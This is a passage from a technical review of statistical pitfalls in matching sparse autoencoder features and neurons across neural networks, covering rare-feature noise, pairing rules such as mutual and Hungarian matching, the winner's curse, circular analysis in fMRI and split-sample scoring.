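How many features are rare enough for this to matter? Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and compared the decoder directions of matched features from separate training runs:

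| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

In a sample of 22,500 tokens, the features in the first two rows, which make up 16% of the total, would fire 1.2 times or less on average. About 78% of the features would fire fewer than 27 times on average, so the top half of the coincidence table describes an ordinary feature at that sample size.

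The similarities in this table are cosines between decoder directions, so features that fire together by chance can't raise them. Rare features match worse than common ones by this measure. In a small sample, activation correlation can show the opposite pattern, because chance inflates the correlations of the rarest features most. A researcher who finds that rare features match unusually well by activation should first suspect that the sample is too small.

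Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a weaker link with firing rate. They labelled a feature stable if its best decoder cosine was at least 0.7 in each of two other training runs, and unstable if it was below 0.7 in both. Ranking features by firing rate put a random stable feature above a random unstable one only 61% of the time (chance is 50%). When they predicted stability from six statistics, leaving out firing rate made no difference. The two results needn't conflict, because Lim and colleagues included only features that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. That rule would remove everything in the first two rows of the table above, where similarity is lowest.

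### Minimum-firing rules

The simplest remedy is to ignore features that fire too rarely. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses SAE features to find the kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, drops features with fewer than 10 non-zero activations. Lim and colleagues used a stricter minimum of 100. If every feature fired exactly 100 times in 1.31 million independent tokens, the best of 8,192 unrelated candidates would typically have a correlation of only 0.01 with a given feature.

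Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, correlated the features of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 small and warned that a correlation may be spurious if it rests on fewer than about 10 tokens where both features fire. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of feature pairs had 10 or fewer joint firings in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million. Low counts are to be expected, since most pairs are unrelated and should seldom fire together. But 10 joint firings don't establish a relation either, because two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 1,000 would fire together on an average of 10 tokens in 10 million, with a correlation of about zero.

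Balcells and colleagues checked whether 10 million tokens were enough by repeating the calculation with 100 million, and found that the correlations changed by only 0.00019 on average. This suggests that the correlations for typical pairs are stable. But each layer pair has about 600 million correlations, nearly all of them close to zero, and a best match depends on the few outliers, which could change much more without noticeably affecting the average.

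Because a feature's firings cluster within documents, requiring a minimum number of separate documents is more useful than requiring a minimum number of tokens. Suppose features stay on throughout a passage, and each is active in d of 150 passages. With d = 3, the best of 16,384 unrelated candidates almost always shares at least two passages with the target, which gives a correlation of at least 0.66. With d = 10, it typically shares five, which gives a correlation of 0.46. Ten passages may contain 1,500 firings, so these features would easily pass a token minimum.

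Any floor can also exclude features that are common enough and admit ones that are too rare, because an observed count is only a noisy estimate of the true rate. Edge and colleagues describe the same trade-off for genetic variants. Under a standard model of evolution, requiring at least 30 copies of each version of a variant in a sample of 250 people keeps over 93% of the variants with a frequency above 5%, and only 0.7% of the variants kept are rarer than that. A lower floor keeps more of the common variants but also more of the rare ones.

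Dropping rare features from a dictionary also changes the population that a match rate describes. In one setting of Lim and colleagues, where the SAE kept 256 active features per token, only 21.4% of the dictionary passed the floor. Stable features made up 3.4% of the whole dictionary but about 16% of the features that passed, and a researcher should report both figures. The same applies to features that never fire in the sample, because their correlations are undefined and the match rate is higher if they are left out than if they are counted as unmatched.

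### Nulls matched on firing rate

Even with a floor, features have very different chance levels. In the coincidence table, an observed best match of 0.10 is unremarkable for a feature that fires 10 times but far above chance for one that fires 300 times. A single cutoff taken from all the null scores pooled together would be too lenient for the first feature and too strict for the second.

Permuting whole passages avoids this, because each unit keeps its own firing count and gets its own null scores. A researcher can also pool the null scores of units that fire about equally often. If tokens were independent, the hypergeometric formula would give the same answer without shuffling.

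Another approach is to compare each match with control features that have similar firing rates. In *Neighbor Crowding*, Lim and colleagues found that their stable features had a median activation correlation of 0.90 with the matched feature in another run, but at most 0.03 with a random feature of similar firing frequency. A single random control would normally be too weak a comparison for the best of thousands of candidates. It is reasonable here because the researchers chose each match by decoder cosine and only then measured its activation correlation, so that correlation was not itself a maximum. The second-best match by cosine also had a median correlation of at most 0.03, so the agreement does not come merely from the features pointing in roughly the same direction.

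How closely to match firing rates is a matter of judgement. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups of features within each SAE by ranking features by firing frequency and pairing each feature in one group with the nearest unused feature in the other. Allowing a gap of 5 percentile points kept 55.2% of the pairs and cut the difference in frequency between the groups from 0.715 standard deviations to 0.034. Allowing 20 points kept 86.2% and cut the difference to 0.165. As the paper notes, matching on frequency doesn't match the type of feature. A feature for punctuation and a feature for a medical topic may fire equally often yet cluster very differently, so a good control should also fire in a similar number of documents.

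Strict requirements can exclude many of the features in a dictionary. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether removing a feature damages predictions of its associated concept, using controls matched on firing rate and activation size. Of 600 selected features, 191 had too few occurrences of their concept in the test text, but only 4 lacked a suitable control.

### Resampling documents and choosing text

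A bootstrap over documents can show how much a correlation depends on a few of them. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until the resample is as large as the original set, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times. If a correlation is 0.33 because only one of the several documents that activate either feature activates both, that document is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and the bootstrap confidence interval extends down to about zero.

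Bootstrapping over documents fails in the worst case, when both features fire only within a single document. Every resample that contains that document gives about the same correlation as before, and the correlation is undefined in every other resample. Discarding the undefined values leaves a very narrow interval, even though the correlation is a coincidence. The interval is therefore informative only if the features fire in some minimum number of documents. The bootstrap also treats the pair as given, so it doesn't correct for choosing the best match from thousands.

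Another remedy is to look for text on which a rare feature fires. A feature that fires once per million tokens would need about 100 million random tokens to fire 100 times, so searching for such text can save a lot of computation. Published examples are one source, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that some activating texts distributed with a popular set of SAEs did not consistently activate their features, probably because of truncation. The paper excludes features that fired on fewer than 90% of their example texts.

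Selecting text because feature A fires on it also biases A's correlation with feature B upwards. Suppose A fires on 0.1% of tokens, and B fires on all of those plus nine times as many others. Their true correlation is about 0.31. In a sample made up half of tokens where A fires and half of random tokens where it doesn't, the correlation is 0.99, because the sample contains hardly any tokens where B fires alone. Weighting each token by the inverse of its chance of selection removes the bias, but the result then depends heavily on the few randomly chosen tokens where B fires. It is better to also collect text selected because B fires on it.

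### Overlap measures

Researchers can also ignore activation strengths and count shared firings. The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does, or m/(k + l − m). Balcells and colleagues use it alongside two one-sided measures, which amount to the share of A's firings where B also fires (m/k) and the share of B's firings where A also fires (m/l). For rare on/off features, the correlation is approximately the square root of the product of these two shares.

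Features A and B can have a correlation of about 0.5 either because B is one of four equal parts of A, or because the two fire equally often and half their firings coincide. The one-sided shares, meaning the fraction of each feature's firings that coincide with the other's, distinguish these cases. They are 0.25 for A and 1 for B in the first case, and 0.5 for both in the second. The Jaccard similarity is 0.25 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so it penalises split features even more than correlation does.

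These measures depend on what counts as firing. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active when it reaches 20% of its own maximum, because maxima vary widely between features. A single extreme activation can then raise the threshold so far that many ordinary activations no longer count. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses one threshold for the whole SAE, the median of all positive activations, to measure how common features are. A feature whose activations are all weak would then seem never to fire.

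None of the overlap measures protects against coincidence. Two features that each fire once, on the same token, score 1 on all of them. For fixed firing counts, every measure increases with m, as the correlation does, so a test of one pair gives the same p-value whichever measure the researcher uses. Searching for the candidate with the highest m/l is particularly risky because, if A fires on 1% of tokens, 1% of the unrelated candidates that fire only once will score 1.

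## Does allowing each unit only one partner remove the inflation?

When each unit is matched to its most similar candidate, several units can share the same one, so a single candidate that resembles many units can account for hundreds of matches. Many researchers prevent this by allowing each candidate at most one partner. This restriction does little to reduce chance similarity in general, because with thousands of unrelated candidates, almost every unit can still get a high-scoring partner of its own.

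### The pairing rules

The table below gives invented similarities between three units in one network (A, B and C) and three in another (X, Y and Z).

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The examples so far use **many-to-one matching**. Each unit is paired with its most similar candidate, so A, B and C are all paired with X.

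**Mutual best matching** keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match, meaning the most similar unit in the other network. A and X are each other's best match, so that pair is kept. Y's best match is also A, and Z's is C, but the best match for both A and C is X, so Y and Z are left unpaired. Dravid and colleagues use this rule to define Rosetta Neurons, their term for the units that two models have in common.

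**One-to-one assignment** gives every unit a different candidate. A greedy version takes the highest score in the table, removes that row and column, and repeats. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) pairs SAE features from different language models this way. In this example, the greedy version pairs A with X, then C with Y, which leaves B with Z at only 0.20. The optimal assignment maximises the total score by pairing B with X and A with Y. A's score falls by 0.10 and C's by 0.05, but B's rises by 0.65.

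Three units have only six possible assignments, but the number grows as N! for N units. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without listing them all. It repeatedly improves the pairing through chains of exchanges like the one between A and B, and its running time grows roughly as the cube of N.

**Soft matching** lets each unit divide its weight among several partners. In the version by Khosla and Williams, each of the Nₓ units in the first network distributes a weight of 1/Nₓ, and each of the N_y units in the second receives a total of 1/N_y. The score is the highest average correlation that any such division can reach. Finding it is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost. If the networks are the same size, dividing the weight brings no advantage, and the optimal one-to-one assignment reaches the highest score.

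If we remove Z from the table, A, B and C still send out a weight of 1/3 each, but X and Y must now receive 1/2 each. The best plan sends all of B's weight to X and all of C's to Y, and splits A's equally between X and Y, for a score of 0.68.

| Rule (all three candidates) | A | B | C | Mean score | Units above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one | X, 0.90 | X, 0.85 | X, 0.40 | 0.72 | 2 |
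| Mutual best | X, 0.90 | none | none | 0.90 | 1 |
| Greedy one-to-one | X, 0.90 | Z, 0.20 | Y, 0.35 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Optimal one-to-one, soft | Y, 0.80 | X, 0.85 | Z, 0.30 | 0.65 | 2 |

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, calculate many-to-one, mutual and greedy match rates, and use the mutual rate as their main measure because it is the most conservative. The mutual rate is never higher than the greedy rate, because the greedy procedure picks up every mutual pair. The greedy rate is never higher than the many-to-one rate, because a unit can't have a greedy match above the threshold unless its best match is above it too. The optimal assignment has no fixed place in this ordering, since it can break up a mutual pair, as it does with A and X.

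### Chance matches under each rule

Suppose each network has N units, and all N² similarities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so no unit has a counterpart.

Under many-to-one matching, each unit is matched to a given candidate with probability 1/N. The probability that a candidate has no matches is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 1/e, or 37%, for large N. Another 37% of candidates have one match, and 26% have two or more. With 16,384 units on each side, the candidate with the most matches typically has about seven. Large numbers of shared partners and unmatched candidates therefore don't indicate a problem with the data.

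A pair is a mutual best match if its score is the highest in both its row and its column. Together these hold 2N − 1 scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(2N − 1). There are N² pairs, so the expected number of mutual best matches is

N² / (2N − 1) ≈ N/2

About half of all units therefore have a mutual partner by chance. For dictionaries of different sizes N and M, the expected number of mutual pairs is NM/(N + M − 1). If the second dictionary is eight times larger than the first, about 89% of the first dictionary's features and 11% of the second's have a mutual partner by chance. Some researchers relax the rule and require only that each unit be among the other's k best matches. With k = 2, about 1.25 such pairs per unit arise by chance.

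Mutual pairs that arise by chance also score slightly higher than ordinary best matches, because each has the highest of 2N − 1 scores instead of N. So the mutual rule removes the weaker half of the chance matches and leaves the stronger ones, which are more likely to pass a threshold.

The earlier example of 32,768 random directions in 30 dimensions shows how little this helps. There, about 17% of units had a best match above 0.7. Requiring the match to be mutual lowers this to about 16%, and a greedy one-to-one pairing falls between the two. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses a stricter rule, exclusive matching, which keeps a pair only if neither member has any other partner above the threshold. That still leaves about 13%. When scores above the threshold are rare, two units seldom compete for the same candidate, so a rule about competition has little to remove. (Cosines between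 random directions are not all independent of one another, but those in a single row and column are, which is all that the mutual and exclusive calculations need.)

*Gaussian Assignment Process* (Lifshits and Tadevosian, 2021) gives a simple argument about one-to-one assignment when scores follow a standard normal distribution. Units are matched one at a time, in any order, each to the highest-scoring candidate still available. The first unit has N candidates, the second has N − 1, and the last has only one. The average score for a unit with m candidates left is about √(2 ln m), which falls very slowly as m shrinks. With N = 32,768, the first unit's score averages 4.13. A unit halfway through the list averages 3.97, and one with only 328 candidates left still averages about 2.9. Only a tiny fraction of units have averages much lower than that.

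This procedure gives a valid assignment, so the optimal one is at least as good. The optimal one can't beat the average of the unrestricted best matches either. As N grows, both limits have the same leading term:

mean optimal one-to-one score ≈ √(2 ln N)

For N = 32,768, the two limits are 3.89 and 4.13. A rough calculation with the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics, gives an optimal average of about 4.03. Giving each candidate only one partner would therefore lower the average chance score by 2 or 3%.

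One-to-one assignment restricts the matches, but it still selects the best of N! possible pairings. *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the highest total has to leading order the same expected value as if all N! totals were independent. *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022) lists several other distributions, including the exponential and the Poisson, for which the optimal total also grows like N times a typical best-of-N score.

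The same inflation appears in a standard test of whether a model has recovered the known factors behind a data set. The test pairs factors with the model's outputs one to one and averages their correlations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) applied it to random outputs unrelated to the factors. With m outputs and n samples, the score grew in proportion to √(2 ln m / n), which is the shortcut formula for an unrestricted best match.

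### Popular candidates

One-to-one pairing helps much more when a few candidates attract most of the matches. *scikit-hubness* (2019) reports that nearest-neighbour searches in high-dimensional data often produce such candidates, which it calls hubs. It also describes antihubs, which are no other point's nearest neighbour, and notes that both become more common as the dimension rises.

The counts in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that SAE features have hubs too. The paper matches features by activation correlation, drops those that respond mainly to punctuation and similar tokens, and then removes many-to-one pairs. In one comparison, 19,549 features from the fifth layer of Pythia-70m had partners in the first layer of Pythia-160m, but only 3,115 of these pairs, or 16%, remained after the last step. If each feature's partner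 were drawn at random from the 32,768 candidates, at least 37% of features would have a partner that no other feature shared. Across all 55 pairs of layers, the share that remained ranged from 16% to 63%.

Some hubs may be real, such as a general feature that several specific ones resemble, but others could come from noise. In the earlier example with 16,384 candidates, a tenth of them changed as slowly as the target, which made their correlations with it much noisier. If all the units in the first network are that slow, nearly all their best matches come from this tenth, and the average best match is 0.26 by chance. Under one-to-one assignment, only a tenth of the units can have a slow partner. Those units score about 0.3 and the rest about 0.03, so the average chance score drops below 0.06. But the remaining chance matches are as strong as before, so a high individual score is no more trustworthy.

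### Repeating the assignment under the null

A permutation test has to repeat the assignment after each shuffle, just as it would repeat a best-match search. If the pairs were held fixed, the null score would average about zero, while the real score for 32,768 unrelated units would average about 4 standard errors per pair.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compares brain-predictive features across different AI models, using their activations on 13,383 short segments of the television series *Friends*. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute correlation. For the null, the paper circularly shifts one model's activations and solves the assignment again at every shift.

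Solving the optimal assignment problem hundreds of times is slow for large dictionaries. A researcher can use greedy assignment instead, as long as the real comparison uses it too.

### One-to-one matching in vision networks

Researchers have compared one-to-one and many-to-one matching since at least 2015, when Li and colleagues applied both to their image classifiers, calling the many-to-one version "semi-matching". Most neurons in the first layer, especially those with high correlations, had the same partner under both methods. Correlations were near 1 for the best pairs and near 0.3 for the worst many-to-one pairs.

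Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the two networks might use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, one of the six must be paired with an almost unrelated neuron, even though both networks represent faces.

The share of neurons without a match above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The first layer has 96 neurons and the fourth has 384, so the larger pool should have made high scores slightly more common in the fourth layer. The number of candidates therefore can't explain the drop in matches.

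Li and colleagues then relaxed the pairing by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough to predict a first-layer neuron fairly well, and 2.5 were enough for the second layer. They took this as evidence that the early layers represent some features with single neurons and spread others over a few. Predictions for later layers were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why.

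### Two dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose applied one-to-one matching to their pair of 32,768-feature SAEs on Pythia-160M. They had trained both SAEs on the sixth MLP layer's output, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder cosines and once on the decoder cosines. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both assignments and passed the 0.7 cutoff on both cosines.

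This definition gave the 42% reported earlier. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. If directions are spread evenly, chance can't explain either result, because the best match by chance would have a cosine of about 0.15 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

The similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of what Paulo and Belrose call orphans, features whose partners are only loosely related to them. The average similarity was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder assignments agreed on the partner, compared with 0.33 when they disagreed. Since 0.33 is still more than twice the chance level for evenly spread directions, orphans are not simply random directions. They may be related to their partners, or both dictionaries may be concentrated in the same part of the space.

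Agreement between the two assignments is useful evidence, though weaker than two independent tests would be. Two unrelated random pairings would agree on an average of just one feature, whatever the size of the dictionary. But Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities are strongly correlated, so a coincidence in one assignment is likely to recur in the other.

Some forced pairs are very poor. One orphan fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner fires on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Their similarity is 0.10, below what the best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach. The orphan's automatic explanation was quite accurate, scoring 0.865 out of 1 in a test of whether it predicts where the feature fires. Evidently, a feature can be interpretable in one dictionary and have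 no close counterpart in the other.

Training more dictionaries reduced the number of orphans only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap between seeds, while longer training raised it. Overlap was also higher for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for those that keep only the k largest activations.

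The relation with firing frequency was less simple. Over 10 million tokens, the features that fired most often were shared with all eight other dictionaries, and the rarest were shared with none. But many orphans fired more often than the average fully shared feature. Between the extremes, firing frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose.

The pairing rule made little difference. Most features had the same similarity under the Hungarian algorithm as under many-to-one matching, and the exceptions were features whose nearest neighbour already had another partner. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same for their GPT-2 dictionaries. Of the features matched under at least one rule, 97.8% were matched under both. They use many-to-one matching because it needs much less computation and gives a separate stability estimate for each feature.

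This agreement shows that popular candidates have little effect on match rates between seeds. It does not show whether the matches exceed chance, because the rules also give almost the same match rate as each other for unrelated random directions.

### One partner or several

The better rule depends on what the researcher wants to know. Many-to-one matching tests whether something like a given unit exists in the other network. One-to-one matching tests whether the two networks have the same kinds of units in the same numbers. Suppose one model has 105 near-duplicate neurons, like the start-of-sequence neurons in GPT-2, and another has 60. Many-to-one matching finds a counterpart for all 105, but one-to-one matching finds counterparts for only 60 of them.

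The main argument for one-to-one matching is that many-to-one scores favour wide networks. Khosla and Williams give an example in which networks P and Q have three units each and nothing in common, while a third network contains copies of all six. Many-to-one matching gives both P and Q a perfect score against the third network, which could suggest that P and Q are alike. Optimal one-to-one matching from the smaller network to the larger has the same problem, because each unit in the smaller network can be paired with its own copy. Soft matching must use all six units of the third network equally, and gives a score of 0.5.

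Popular candidates can also distort later steps of an analysis. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* compares the geometry of the features after matching them. Excluding many-to-one matches raised its similarity score for one pair of layers from 0.03 to 0.35. For most other pairs the score changed little, and for a few it fell.

The case for many-to-one matching is strongest when dictionaries differ in size, because larger ones often split a feature into several. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a San Francisco feature in a 1-million-feature SAE that splits into two features in a 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in a 34-million-feature SAE. One-to-one matching can pair only one of the eleven with the original. It also limits the largest dictionary's match rate against the smallest to about 3%, because at most 1 million of its 34 million features can have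 a partner.

Even many-to-one matching can miss a split feature if each part is too narrow to pass the threshold. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched human-labelled concepts in images with up to three SAE features each, which consistently gave higher scores than using a single feature. But combinations also score higher by chance, so the null has to repeat the search over sets of features.

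Soft matching with equal weights doesn't solve the splitting problem. A general feature has the same weight as each of its four parts, so it has only enough weight for one of them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses optimal transport with weights based on how strongly features activate. If the four parts together are as active as the general feature, its weight can cover all of them.

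Reporting more than one measure reveals these effects. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the average best-match cosine, the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the stricter shared count of Paulo and Belrose. For many-to-one matching, reporting how many different candidates serve as partners would also help. In a table of independent scores, about 63% of candidates do, and a much lower figure suggests that a few candidates account for most matches. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared SAEs trained on different data sets and found match rates of 26 to 59%. Exclusive matching lowered these only to 25 to 57%, so hardly any of the matches involved competition for a partner.

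No rule that pairs single units can recover features that two networks combine differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) consider two networks with the same independent features. A neuron in one network combines features 1 and 2, and its closest counterpart in the other combines features 2 and 3. If each neuron weights its two features equally, the correlation between the neurons is only 0.5. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

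They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair often represented the same features, but almost no neuron had a best match above 0.5. Replacing the neurons with SAE features sharply raised the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The score fell for the networks with 8 neurons, probably because the networks in a pair had stored fewer of the same features.

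## What goes wrong when the same data choose and score the match?

Every pairing rule in the last section uses the table of similarities twice, first to choose a unit's partner and then to score that partner using the same entry. If the entries contain noise, the partner is chosen partly because of the noise, and its score is too high.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

In 2009, neuroscientists argued about this problem in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers usually select some of the voxels and analyse only those in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call an analysis circular when its assumptions distort its results, which can happen when the same data are used both to select voxels and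 to analyse them. They checked 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 (42%). They did not think that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims.

In one demonstration, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the object's category and the person's task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when random numbers replaced the brain recordings. When the researchers kept the test data out of the voxel selection, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy fell to chance for the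 task and to about 75% for the category. Splitting the data therefore doesn't help if an earlier selection step used both parts.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined published correlations between brain activity and personality. They estimated that even a perfect relation should produce a correlation of only about 0.74, because both measurements are unreliable, yet many published values were higher. They asked the researchers how those values had been calculated and got replies for 53 studies. In 28 of these, the researchers had picked voxels for their correlation with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

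To illustrate the problem, Vul and colleagues searched 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days for those whose daily changes correlated most strongly with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska. The correlations of the selected stocks averaged −0.87. By the exact law given earlier, the strongest negative correlation among 3,315 independent stocks would be about −0.89 by chance.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single-step test, and that the correlation only describes a region that has already passed it. Vul and colleagues, in their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), noted that even these critics accepted that the reported values were inflated. They also quoted papers that had treated such values as estimates of strength.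 They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56.

Both sides make a point that applies to matching units. A permutation test that repeats the search for the best match can show, without new data, that a match exceeds chance. But it does not measure how similar the two units are, and the selected score overstates their similarity. Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), describes the problem as a type of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI.

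### The winner's curse

The usual name for this inflation comes from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the item. For matching, write the measured correlation between a unit and candidate j as

rⱼ = ρⱼ + eⱼ

where ρⱼ is the correlation over unlimited text and eⱼ is sampling noise. On average the noise is zero for a candidate chosen in advance. For the candidate with the highest rⱼ it is usually positive, because positive noise helped that candidate to win.

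We can work out the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose the true correlations of the candidates follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The best of p candidates then has a measured correlation of about z√(τ² + σ²), with z from the normal table as before. The expected true correlation of that candidate is only a fraction of its measured one:

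expected true correlation = measured correlation × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The table applies this to 16,384 candidates, for which z is 3.84. The noise is 1/√n, where n is the effective sample size.

| Effective sample size | Spread of true correlations (τ) | Selected score | Same partner on new text | Highest true correlation of any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
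| 15,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Selection inflates scores much less for units with a clear counterpart. If one candidate has a true correlation of 0.8 and the others are unrelated, that candidate almost always scores highest, even with an effective sample of 150, and its score averages about 0.8 on both the text used to choose it and new text. The larger inflation for unmatched units makes them look more like matched ones.

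*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a related error, in which researchers group neurons by their activity at baseline and then find that the quiet group became more active. Some of those neurons only looked quiet because of noise in the first measurement, so we would expect their activity to rise in the second even if nothing had changed.

Reporting only the correlations that pass a threshold also inflates them, even if nobody searches for a partner. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, considers brain regions that researchers define in advance, each with a true correlation of 0.4 with some behaviour. With 20 people and a significance level of 0.005, each region has a 13% chance of passing. A region needs a measured correlation of at least 0.6 to pass, and those that do average 0.69. Yarkoni concludes that small samples and strict thresholds explain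 most of the inflation in the fMRI literature. He also describes two studies of the same effect. The first, with 14 people, found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and the second, with 53 people, found −0.28.

The same thing happens when a researcher reports the average score of only the units that pass a cutoff. Suppose the true correlation between a unit and its partner is 0.65. With an effective sample of 150, the measured correlation exceeds a cutoff of 0.7 about 13% of the time, and whenever it does, it is at least 0.05 too high.

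### Choosing on one set of documents and scoring on another

The standard remedy is to measure the chosen pair again on data that played no part in the choice. For unit matching, a researcher would:

1. Divide the documents at random into two halves.
2. Compute all the similarities on the first half, choose a partner for each unit, and apply any filters.
3. Compute the similarity of each chosen pair on the second half.
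4. Swap the halves, repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the two scores for each unit.

In the earlier example of 150 passages, with units that stay constant within each passage, the best of 16,384 unrelated candidates has a correlation of about 0.31 with a given unit. On 150 new passages, the same pair has an expected correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Only about one unit in 16,384 would reach 0.31 again. The average score over a whole dictionary would fall from 0.31 to nearly zero.

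A researcher with no new passages can split the original 150 in half, choose the match on one half, and score it on the other. The match's score on the first half rises to about 0.43, because scores from 75 passages are noisier than scores from 150. Its score on the second half still averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Swapping the halves and averaging the two held-out scores reduces the standard deviation to about 0.08.

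The split has to follow document boundaries. If the researcher in this example assigned individual tokens to the two halves at random, nearly every passage would contribute to both. Because the units are constant within passages, the second half would repeat the coincidences of the first, and the "new" correlation would again be about 0.31. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the same warning about fMRI, where consecutive measurements share noise, and advise dividing the data by whole scanner runs. Copies of a document should stay in the same half for the same reason.

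Everything that depends on the activations belongs in step 2, including the choice of layer and any rule for dropping features. The swap also shows how often both halves choose the same partner, a useful check that takes no extra work. With 16,384 unrelated and equally noisy candidates, the halves would agree for about one unit in 16,384.

A split-sample score is a fair estimate of the chosen partner's true correlation, but that partner may not be the best one available. In the second row of the table above, the chosen partner has an average true correlation of 0.21, although some candidate has one of 0.31. Using more of the data to choose partners reduces this loss. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher chooses partners on nine-tenths of the documents, scores them on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been used once for scoring. The search for partners has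 to be rerun each time, which takes much more computation for large dictionaries.

### Overlap that survives on new text

The first and last rows of the table both have a selected score of 0.31. On new text, the first row's score falls to zero because it was all noise, while the last row's stays at 0.31. But the last row doesn't contain a counterpart either. Its candidates' true correlations follow a bell curve centered on zero, as they might if both layers mixed the same properties of the text in different ways, and the selected match is the one furthest out on that curve.

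With a random rotation, by contrast, the best of 16,384 random mixtures would also score about 0.3, so the excess correlation would be close to zero. Held-out scoring barely reduces structural overlap when there is enough text. For example, de Varda and colleagues computed their scores on held-out sentences, yet a random rotation barely lowered them.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a similar distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge, which present what a field already knows as a new finding. Researchers can detect the first kind with new data from the same source, but to detect the second they need to compare their result with a benchmark that already includes the existing knowledge. In unit matching, a rotated layer is such a benchmark.

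### Pairing by activations and scoring by weights

Another way to avoid using the same numbers twice is to choose partners by one measurement and score them by another. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Michael Lan and colleagues, does this for SAE features. It examines whether two models' features are arranged in a geometrically similar way, even if the individual features differ.

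They first ran both models on a small amount of text: 30,000 tokens for Pythia models, 22,500 for Gemma models and 10,000 for Llama models. After pairing each feature with its best match by activation correlation, they dropped a pair if

- either feature had a space, new line, punctuation mark or padding token among the five tokens that activated it most,
- the two features had no word in common among those top five tokens,
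- their correlation was below 0.1, or
- another feature had the same partner.

Usually 10 to 30% of the pairs survived, and 7% in the Llama comparison.

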